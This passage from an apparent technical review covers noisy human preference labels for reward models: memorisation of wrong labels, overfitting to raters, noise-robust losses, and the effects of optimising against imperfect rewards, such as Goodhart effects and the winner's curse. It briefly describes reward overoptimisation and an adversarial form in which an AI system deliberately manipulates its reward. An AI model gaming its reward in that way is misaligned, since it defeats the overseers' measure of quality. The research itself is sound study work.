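weight = variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance of this person's estimate)

The weight a model gives to a person's own ratings has the same form as reliability, but it uses true differences between people instead of true differences between answers. If someone has given few ratings, the estimate of how they rate is noisy, so the model treats them almost like the average person. On PRISM's 100-point scale, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points when everyone shared one formula and 23.7 when each of 1,394 people had their own. Pulling the individual formulas towards the average reduced the error to 23.3.

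Most of that gain came from learning how high or low each person tends to score. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person preferred stayed at 68.3%, because a person's leniency affects both answers equally. The better score predictions therefore don't show that the model learned anyone's taste.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that habits in using the response options are stable. The study gave language models examples of one annotator's past judgements, sometimes with the annotator's spoken explanations. This raised accuracy on that person's other judgements by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model with no examples. People who answered "neutral" more often when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness (a correlation of 0.73, though only ten people did both tasks). How easy a person was to predict did not carry over between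 the tasks in the same way.

If a model predicts someone's new judgements better from their own past choices than from another person's, some of the difference between the two people must be stable. A failure to predict is harder to interpret, because the labels may be noisy or the model may have missed a real preference. For example, the reward models in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. Trained annotators agreed only moderately on those ratings, and without repeat ratings from the users themselves, we can't tell how far 0.3 is from the highest correlation that the users' own consistency allows.

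Some researchers now collect repeat judgments from the same people. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want robots to do in social situations, every participant judges the same 20 scenarios twice, and the overall result gives more weight to those who answer more consistently. But consistency can't show that participants understood the question in the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" may do so every time.

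Stable disagreement also doesn't prove that both sides are right. Chew and colleagues found that some pairs of annotators endorsed each other's labels more than others did, after accounting for item difficulty and reviewer strictness. They warn that such a pair may share a shortcut or have learned from the same examples. They also warn that a lasting split may separate experts from novices, in which case a model personalised to the novices would repeat their mistakes.

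## How does a model overfit to the noise in human feedback?

A reward model may learn one person's habits, which helps it predict that person's labels but not anyone else's. This is a form of *overfitting*, in which a model fits features of its training data that don't carry over to new data. In human feedback, those features may come from the particular raters or from a single item, such as a pair on which someone clicked the wrong button. They may also come from one round of data collection, such as which chatbots wrote the answers.

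Random errors cancel out only when a model has to treat many pairs alike. A large model can also treat a pair as a special case and *memorise* its label, even if the label is wrong.

### When memorising begins

Suppose that correct answers should always beat incorrect ones, but 20% of labels are flipped at random. Early in training, the model learns to give correct answers higher rewards, even in the flipped pairs, because most labels favour them. As the reward gap grows, each correct label has less effect on training and each flipped label has more. Their total effects cancel out at a gap of 1.39, where the model gives the correct answer an 80% chance of winning. No rule based on correctness alone can fit the labels better. To fit them more closely, the model has to find something that distinguishes the flipped pairs, such as an unusual phrase in a prompt.

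*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported that image classifiers learned simple patterns before they memorised examples. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same order in small language models that learned to add four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 sums in the training set, 5% had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of these sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong digits. By the end, it had memorised almost all the wrong answers but still did almost perfectly on new sums.

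Networks can also fit wrong labels before right ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders and found that they fitted wrong labels slightly sooner. The same happened with images of handwritten digits. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, and suggest that each wrong label can then change the network more than each right one. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the arithmetic networks had learned the rule. Their answers to new questions were poor, but became nearly perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights.

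A model can therefore memorise wrong labels and still learn the general rule. But these tasks have exact rules and the errors were random, while human preferences follow no exact rule and people's errors often have a pattern.

Accuracy above the noise ceiling on training labels is a simple sign of memorisation. A reward model can exceed the ceiling on these labels because it has seen their errors. For HH-RLHF, agreement of 63% implies a ceiling of at most about 75%. If a model matches 90% of the labels it trained on, at least 15 percentage points must come from fitting those particular labels or the people who gave them. A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model can memorise some labels and get others wrong.

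### What 25 reward models memorised

To find out which preference pairs reward models memorise, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same model many times on overlapping parts of a dataset. They used PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from 770 people. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models, starting from a Llama model with a billion parameters. Each person's pairs were in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. The measure is called *counterfactual memorisation*:

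memorisation = average probability of the chosen answer when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

If the 20 models that trained on a pair give the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, and the five that didn't give it 30%, the pair's memorisation is 0.6. If both groups give it 90%, memorisation is zero, because the five could predict the label from other people's pairs.

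Most pairs scored high both ways, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To predict which pairs the models had memorised, the researchers then used information about the raters and differences between the two answers, such as length, politeness and emotion. These features explained 39% of the variance in memorisation for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment.

PRISM records how much higher a person scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. The models did better on training pairs with larger margins, but the margin made little difference on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would use general rules for easy pairs, where the margin is large, and memorise the difficult ones.

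That ideal is questionable when labels are noisy. People are most likely to change their labels on close pairs if they judge them again, so a model that memorised those labels would memorise more chance errors. The PRISM result may also come partly from the training method, which used people's margins in the loss. Community Alignment showed a similar pattern without using margins in the loss, but its margins are estimates from different users' judgements of the same answers.

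**Traces of how the data were collected.** In PRISM, the answers in the first turn of each conversation came from a pool of 21 chatbots. The strongest predictor of whether a reward model memorised a pair of answers was which chatbots had written them. The reward models could distinguish the chatbots' styles and favoured those that people usually preferred. When someone preferred an answer from a usually unpopular chatbot, the models did badly on that pair unless they had trained on it.

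A chatbot's style is a reasonable clue to quality in PRISM, because some chatbots were better than others. It is much less useful when developers tune a language model, because all the answers come from that one model.

In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers, and the models trained on this dataset instead memorised pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment. They didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or topics, so Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the effect to the recruitment wave. But it is hard to separate the effect of the wave from that of education, because so few of these people were in the first wave.

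On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on simple cues such as length and whether an answer did what the user asked. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as pairs in which someone preferred a very short answer or a refusal. Wu's models favoured longer answers even after training on labels that were pure noise, so the length cue may not come only from the labels. Signs of sycophancy contributed little overall.

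A smaller set of runs with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorisation. Both models are small, and the researchers updated only about 2% of the smaller one's parameters, which usually reduces memorisation. Updating all the parameters of a larger model might therefore lead to more memorisation.

### A rater's taste or a slip?

The study's measure of memorisation doesn't distinguish mistaken labels from unusual preferences. Suppose one person always prefers short answers, while another usually prefers long ones but clicks on a short answer by accident. Models trained without these two labels will predict the long answer both times, while models trained with them can learn to predict the short one. Memorisation is therefore high for both labels, although only the second is an error.

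Holding out all of a person's pairs at once makes it harder to tell whether a model has memorised labels or learned that person's taste. The first person's pairs include many choices of short answers. Models trained on them might learn to associate that person's style of prompt with a preference for short answers, without memorising any single label. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their method could confuse differences between pairs with differences between people. They think this unlikely, because memorisation varied much more among one person's pairs than between people. But a person can have different tastes on different topics, so this variation doesn't show that the memorised labels were errors.

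A third group of models, trained on the person's other pairs but not on the pair in question, would help if given a code identifying the person. If these models predicted the short answer, that choice would fit the person's usual taste. If only the models trained on that exact pair predicted it, the label would be either a slip or a preference specific to that pair, and the person would have to judge the pair again to show which.

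The memorisation scores are also quite noisy, since each one depends on only five models that hadn't seen the pair. The links with length, chatbots and recruitment are associations, and the researchers didn't change any of these features to test its effect.

### Learning the annotator instead of the task

Researchers noticed a related problem before reward models became common. In many language datasets, annotators write the questions or sentences as well as the labels. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether the language model BERT learned individual annotators' writing habits in three such datasets.

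Adding a code that identified each example's annotator raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify the most productive annotators from the text alone.

The researchers then tested BERT on questions from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with an ordinary random split. Each test set had only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy fell in all five tests. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the tests.

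To check whether new annotators had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliar writing habits had caused much of the difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed for MNLI, which has far more examples and depends less on a few people.

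A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), found a similar effect with people who only rated texts. It trained Llama 3 on 147,000 judgements of qualities such as offensiveness and politeness, made by 2,614 people. When the model predicted how these same people would rate new texts, adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, and adding a code unique to each rater improved them much more. Neither helped with raters who weren't in the training data. The code could not have helped there, because the model had never seen it, but the demographic information could have. That information had mostly improved predictions for raters whose combination of attributes was unique, and so identified them as a code would.

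Learning these raters' stable habits is useful in a system for those particular people, but it is overfitting in a system for everyone else.

### Holding out raters as well as items

A random split puts the same raters in both the training set and the test set, so it rewards a model for learning their habits. Geva and colleagues therefore recommend using different people for each. A complete test would compare accuracy in four settings:

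| Test labels | What the accuracy reveals |
|---|---|
| The training labels themselves | Everything the model learned, including memorised errors |
| New items, same raters | What carries over to other items, including these raters' habits |
| Same items, new raters | What carries over to other people, including quirks of these items |
| New items, new raters | What carries over to both |

For InstructGPT, OpenAI split its labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Accuracy was 69.6% for new labellers and 72.4% for those in the training groups. (The paper appears to swap the two descriptions, since it concludes that the models generalise well.) The difference of about 3 points suggests little overfitting to individuals. But all the labellers came from one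 pool, so the test couldn't reveal a taste they all shared.

More labels from the same people can't replace more people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training labels can differ from its error across the whole population. With many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to:

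√((W/n + B) / m)

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each. W measures how much the model's error varies across one rater's labels, and B measures how much its average error varies between raters. Suppose W is 0.10 and B is 0.02. If 20 raters each give 500 labels, the expression equals 0.032, and even unlimited labels from the same 20 raters would barely change it. If 2,000 raters each give five labels, the total is still 10,000, but the expression falls to 0.0045.

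For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when every label comes from a newly drawn rater. But a developer who followed this strictly could not check any rater's consistency, because each rater would give only one label.

### Testing against new labels

Relabeling the test pairs is another way to detect overfitting. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reward model and noise-resistant ones on HH-RLHF, then tested them against both the original labels and new labels from GPT-4. The ordinary model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell clearly on both sets of labels. Before the fall, it was more accurate than the noise-resistant models on the original labels but not on GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model's higher peak came from fitting noise.

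If so, the model learned a pattern that recurs in the raters' labels but not in GPT-4's, such as a shared taste for a certain style, rather than random error. It hadn't trained on the test labels, so it couldn't have predicted random errors in them, such as accidental clicks. The comparison doesn't show whether the raters or GPT-4 were right, since GPT-4 has its own biases.

Researchers can also relabel the training pairs and retrain the model. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) used an automatic method to choose safety rules for each pair in HH-RLHF and relabel the pair by those rules. Reward models trained on the new labels usually did better on the safety part of RewardBench than models trained on the human labels. But relabelling by rules corrects mistakes and also changes the standard of judgement, so the improvement could come from either.

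New labels for the same pairs, from the same pool of raters, would isolate the random errors better. The raters' shared standard would stay the same, but their accidental clicks would fall on different pairs. If a model matched its training labels much more often than the new ones, the difference would measure how far it had fitted the particular labels it was trained on.

### Fewer passes over the data

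The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In Verhoeven and colleagues' study, accuracy on held-out labels was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three passes. The researchers trained for longer to study memorisation.

The best point to stop training varies. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in reward models, cites earlier work in which one pass through the data was best. Its own models usually trained for one or two passes, and accuracy hadn't fallen much after five. Stopping early relies on the model learning general patterns before individual errors, which didn't happen in Liu and Lu's experiments. It also doesn't keep the model from learning a taste that most raters share, because the model learns that early, like any other common pattern.

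### Losses that allow for mistakes

A standard reward model can always fit a label more closely by widening the reward gap, so one wrong label can keep pushing without limit. *Label smoothing* prevents this by treating each label as slightly uncertain:

loss = −(1 − α) × log(p) − α × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives the answer the person chose, and α is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. The loss is lowest when p equals 1 − α. The best reward gap is 2.9 when α is 0.05 and 1.4 when α is 0.2. A model can still memorise which answer won, but raising p above 1 − α does not lower the loss.

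A *noise-corrected loss* instead builds the flip rate, e, into the prediction. If the model thinks an answer truly deserves to win with probability p, the chance that the recorded label favours it is:

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

If e, the share of comparisons flipped at random, is 20%, an answer that would win 73% of the time without flips should win 64% of the recorded comparisons. The model learns to predict the 64% while its underlying rewards keep the original gap of 1, which undoes the shrinkage that random flips cause.

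The correction also weakens the push from improbable labels. When the model favours one answer by a gap of 3, a label for the other answer normally pushes about 20 times as hard as a label that agrees with the model. With the correction and e at 20%, it pushes only 3.4 times as hard, because the loss accounts for the chance that the label is wrong.

In their simplest form, both methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *CleanRM* (2026) instead proposes using a small number of clean labels to correct for errors that vary from item to item.

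*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares its own method with one that needs a trusted set of clean labels. To build that set, the researchers took 256 or 512 existing pairs, depending on the dataset, and flipped any label that three language models all judged wrong. Any bias the three models share would pass into the trusted labels.

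### Letting reward models find the wrong labels

Wang and colleagues tried to identify which labels were wrong. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders and averaged the reward gap for each pair, which is the reward for the answer the person chose minus the reward for the one they rejected. For about 25% of pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning the models on average favoured the rejected answer. A similar calculation on the test pairs matched GPT-4's judgements well. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest.

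They then flipped the 10% of training labels with the lowest gaps, trained a new reward model and used it to tune a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo compared this chatbot's answers with those of one tuned in the ordinary way. On 100 harmful prompts, the new chatbot won 66 times and lost 10. On 100 requests for help, each won 20 times and the rest were ties.

Flipping labels in this way assumes that the reward models are right when they contradict a person. If they rely too much on length, they will also contradict people who had good reason to prefer a short answer. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models predict such choices badly, so flipping these labels could strengthen the bias. The ten models had also trained on the labels they were checking, and may have memorised some of the errors. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) avoids this second problem by having six publicly available reward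 models vote on each label, though biases common to most reward models would remain.

### Dropping labels that contradict their neighbours

Pan and colleagues, who estimated noise rates with Cleanlab, designed a method called SelectiveRM that ignores suspicious labels during training. It uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of points. Here one set contains the answers with their human labels, and the other contains the same answers with the model's predicted rewards. The cost of matching answer i with answer j is:

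cost = squared distance between their meanings + loss between label i and prediction j

SelectiveRM measures how similar two texts are by the distance between their numerical representations. A label is easy to match if it agrees with the rewards the model predicts for similar answers, and hard to match if it contradicts them. In each update, SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the data, so the labels that are hardest to match have no influence on that update. It repeats the selection as the model learns.

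Pan and colleagues tested the method by flipping training labels in three datasets and measuring squared error on unaltered test labels. They also tested simpler versions, including one that kept all the data and another that ignored meaning.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
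| Best earlier method (ILDE) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM, keeping all labels | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| SelectiveRM, ignoring meaning | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Full SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM clearly beat the ordinary loss but only narrowly beat the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from dropping labels, since the version that ignored meaning did nearly as well as the full one. Language models tuned with SelectiveRM also scored higher on safety tests. On HarmBench, for example, one model's score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 and another's from 0.953 to 0.965.

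The method works best when the share of labels it keeps is close to the share that is correct. Pan and colleagues knew the correct share because they had flipped the labels themselves, but a developer with real data would have to estimate it. They also trained only a small network on top of an existing reward model, whose representations may already have separated good answers from bad ones. Errors might be harder to detect without those representations.

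SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar answers more than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if errors follow a consistent pattern. If most raters prefer longer answers, their labels agree with each other, and the method may discard the labels of the few who judged accuracy instead.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep conflicting labels and try to learn from the conflict. Their reward model for robots has four parts, called experts, that can each learn a different standard of judgement. The model weights the experts separately for each recorded movement. It had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks they tested, ahead of a method that filters out suspicious labels. But the weights depend only on the movement, because the model has no information about who judged it. If two people consistently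 disagree about the same pair of movements, the model still makes the same prediction for both.

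## What happens when a system is optimised against a noisy reward?

Best-of-n selection and language model tuning both favour answers with high rewards. An answer can get a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Averaging a rater's repeated scores removes some of the noise, but a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so averaging can't reduce its errors. A system that searches through enough answers will find the ones the reward model overrates most.

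Some of the reward model's errors come from noisy labels. Others come from having too few labels, a model that is too small, or answers unlike any in the training data. The reward model can therefore be less reliable than the labels across the answers a system has to choose from. It can also be more reliable, if it learned from enough labels for their random errors to cancel out.

### How much of a high reward is real?

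Kelley's formula, named after the psychologist Truman Kelley, estimates a true score from an observed one:

expected true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

To derive it, take the straight line that best predicts the true score T from the observed score X. Its slope is the covariance of T and X divided by Var(X). That covariance equals Var(T), so the slope is Var(T)/Var(X), which is the reliability. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* describes the result as the best linear predictor of the true score. When true scores and errors are both normally distributed, it is also the exact average true score of everything with that observed score.

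The estimate is closer to the mean than the observed score because high scores tend to contain positive errors. Even if errors are unrelated to true scores, they are correlated with observed scores because observed scores include them. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* makes this point about people taking psychological tests. The correlation between error and observed score is √(1 − reliability), or 0.71 when the reliability is 0.5.

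Suppose a system draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. True scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's reliability is 0.5, so the rewards have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's reward is on average 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5, above the mean. By Kelley's formula, its true score is on average only half that, or 1.25, above the mean, compared with 1.77 if the reward measured true scores perfectly.

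| Answers drawn | Gain with a perfect measure | Measured gain, reliability 0.5 | True gain, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The true gain keeps rising with n, but more slowly than it would with a perfect measure. It is always the gain from a perfect measure multiplied by a constant, here 0.71, which is the square root of the reliability. With this reward model, a system needs about 100 answers to gain as much as it would from 16 with a perfect measure.

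According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same formula as Kelley's for reward models and used it to describe *regressional Goodhart*, the mildest form of the law. Some of the search selects for errors instead of quality, so the true gain is smaller than the measured gain. But if independent Gaussian error were the only problem, more searching would never make the chosen answers worse.

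### The winner's curse

Economists call this kind of disappointment the *winner's curse*, and animal breeders have long had an equation for it. If the chosen parents exceed the herd's average by 10 units on a trait with a heritability of 0.3, their offspring will exceed the average by about 3. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this equation to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. It replaces heritability with reliability, the share of the variance in the candidates' measured gains that comes from real differences between them.

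In their main experiments, a Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its instructions at a time. The system tested each version on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 other questions. The experiments used no human ratings, and the noise came mainly from the small number of test questions, so the results concern the statistics of choosing versions by noisy scores rather than human signals.

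With 16 test questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's advantage over the other candidates carried over to new questions, depending on the model and task. The reliability term predicted this share fairly well, with an average error of 0.06 assuming a Gaussian distribution of gains and 0.03 using the actual distribution.

Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse, and noise can hide the damage. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the rewrite will still look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain will average 2.6 points, so the system will record progress while its accuracy falls.

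In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, the final score on the test questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other questions when there were 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. For a newer Qwen model that started from good instructions, the reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

The noise had a less consistent effect on the systems' actual improvement. When sorting questions by type, the smaller model gained 24 points with 256 test questions and 14 points with 16 questions. On school maths problems, the number of test questions made no clear difference. An early result suggested that noisy selection could leave a system worse than it started, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

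### When extreme errors are too common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. The paper proves that if errors are independent of true scores and have a much heavier tail, the average true score of accepted answers falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer as the reward required for acceptance rises. This happens because an extremely high reward is then far more likely to come from an enormous error than from a very high true score.

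A hypothetical glitch has a similar effect. Suppose the reward model with a reliability of 0.5 also gives one answer in 1,000 between 100 and 1,000 extra points, regardless of quality. Whenever such an answer is in the draw, it gets the highest score, even though its quality is about average.

| Answers drawn | Chance that a glitch wins | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
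| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

With 16 answers, the glitch is almost undetectable. With 5,000, selection is no better than choosing at random.

The usual KL penalty, which discourages a tuned language model from moving far from the original, doesn't rule this out. Suppose the error in the reward has a heavy tail, so that it exceeds t with probability 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. If tuning raised the share of such answers to 1%, the average reward would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.08. One answer in a trillion has an error above a million. Raising that share to one in 100,000 would also add at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. A language model could therefore get a very high average reward while staying almost identical to the original. With a light tail, where the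 probability is e^−t, raising the share of errors above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. Starling 7B's rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, and so were a smaller model's rewards for random text. Starling's rewards for random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also ran an automated search for text with extreme rewards, but using its best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.

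These tests suggest light tails, though they measured rewards rather than errors, covered only two fairly small models, and could not search all possible text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that heavy tails probably don't explain why real reward models fail under optimisation, and suspect that errors depend on an answer's quality.

### When worse answers have larger errors

Suppose half of a language model's answers are good, with a true score of 1, and half are bad, with a true score of −1. A reward model scores them with errors that average zero in both groups but have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 3 for bad ones. It ranks a good answer above a bad one 74% of the time, which would look respectable on a benchmark.

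A good answer needs an error of 4 standard deviations to get a reward above 5, while a bad answer needs an error of only 2, so bad answers get rewards that high about 700 times as often. Choosing an answer at random gives a good one 50% of the time. Choosing the higher-scored of two answers raises this to 62%, but choosing the highest-scored of 64 lowers it to about 7%.

These errors are Gaussian and average zero at every level of quality, so they have no heavy tail or bias, yet searching through more answers still makes the result worse. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens with several kinds of error when true scores have an upper and lower limit.

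| Error | True score of the chosen answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Rises towards the best possible score |
| Laplace, with an exponential tail | Rises, then levels off |
| Student's t, with a heavy tail | Eventually returns to the average |
| Gaussian, largest for the worst answers | Can fall to the level of the worst answers |

Their analysis starts from an exact formula. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true score at rank u. Then:

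average true score of the best of n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ gives nearly all the weight to the top of the ranking. With n at 64, half of the chosen answers come from roughly the top 1%. A reward model that does well on most answers can therefore still fail at selection if its rewards are misleading in that top 1%. For the same reason, a test with 32 answers per prompt can't show what would happen with 1,000.

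Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct more often than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With Starling 7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when choosing from two and was 5.9 points lower when choosing from 32.

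When a limit on n was set using half of the data and tested on the other half, it raised accuracy across the six failing combinations by 9.2 points compared with always choosing the best of 32. A reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the new statistic did, so the standard benchmarks remain useful. Both measures need answers that someone can check, which makes them harder to apply to open-ended conversation.

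### When a system can steer towards errors

Reinforcement learning changes what the language model writes, whereas best-of-n selection only chooses among answers the model would have written anyway. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, such as rewarding length, training can exploit it by making every answer longer. Training can't easily exploit a reward model that overrates scattered, unrelated answers.

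Gao and colleagues describe how optimising against a reward model can go wrong. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that the reward model saw in training, but past some point extra length stops helping while the reward keeps rising. They call this *extremal Goodhart*, because the relationship between reward and quality breaks down at the extremes. They also mention an adversarial form, in which an AI system deliberately manipulates the reward, but they expected their models to be too weak to do this.

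Their 2022 experiments produced the first scaling laws for the problem. Because human labels are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people, and its rewards counted as the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and found these formulas for the true gain:

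- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the true reward fell.

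The labels in these experiments contained no random error, because the 6-billion-parameter model always chose the answer with the higher true reward. The true reward still declined, so perfectly reliable labels don't prevent over-optimisation if the reward model learns from a limited number of them.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved them substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

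### A revised law, with a third of the labels flipped

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the tuned model and the original. The theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. Even if every true score were known, the gain would be at most proportional to √K, because a small divergence allows only a small shift towards the best answers. M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of these exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation adds nothing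 and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gain grew nearly in line with √log M. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the results don't show which rule is right. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

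They then repeated the test for the two smaller reward models with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, which flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same rule still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, so the gain grew in a similar way with noisy labels. But the researchers fitted a separate curve to each set of results, so the fits don't show how much of the gain the noise removed.

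The rule suggests that the loss could be modest with this much data. If the flips were spread evenly, 300,000 labels would be about as useful as 32,000 correct ones, by the rule of thumb for flipped labels. The theoretical limit would then fall by only about 9%, if every comparison were relevant to every prompt. The real flips fell mostly on close pairs, so they should do even less harm. But because the limit grows so slowly, improving it takes far more data. With 300,000 comparisons, √log M is only 40% higher than with 600.

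The rule gives the rate at which a KL budget should grow, but not its size. The size also depends on how much the comparisons reveal about new prompts, which is hard to measure. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning. An AI model supplied the labels, so the experiments couldn't test errors that human raters share.

### Shrinking scores and measuring again

Kelley's formula corrects for random error by shrinking an inflated score towards the mean. If every answer's score has the same reliability, shrinking leaves the order unchanged, so the system chooses the same answer and only the estimated gain becomes more accurate. The choice can change when reliabilities differ. Suppose the mean rating is 4 and a single rating has a reliability of 0.5. One answer has a single rating of 6.0, and another has four ratings that average 5.6, with a reliability of 0.8 for the average. After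 shrinking, the first has an expected true score of 5.0 and the second 5.3, so the system chooses the second.

In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantages over the other candidates were on average 5.0 points too high. Shrinking the estimates reduced this error to 0.6 points. But using shrunken estimates to decide whether to accept each rewrite didn't improve complete runs, which ended 2.1 points lower than runs that accepted any apparent improvement (p = 0.06). Shrinking also can't remove an error that all the candidates share, such as an unlucky score for the instructions they would replace.

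A fresh measurement of the chosen candidate is better for reporting because its errors did not influence the choice. Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 questions that the system had not used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, for a tenth of the cost of the run. The remaining error is as large as many of the gains.

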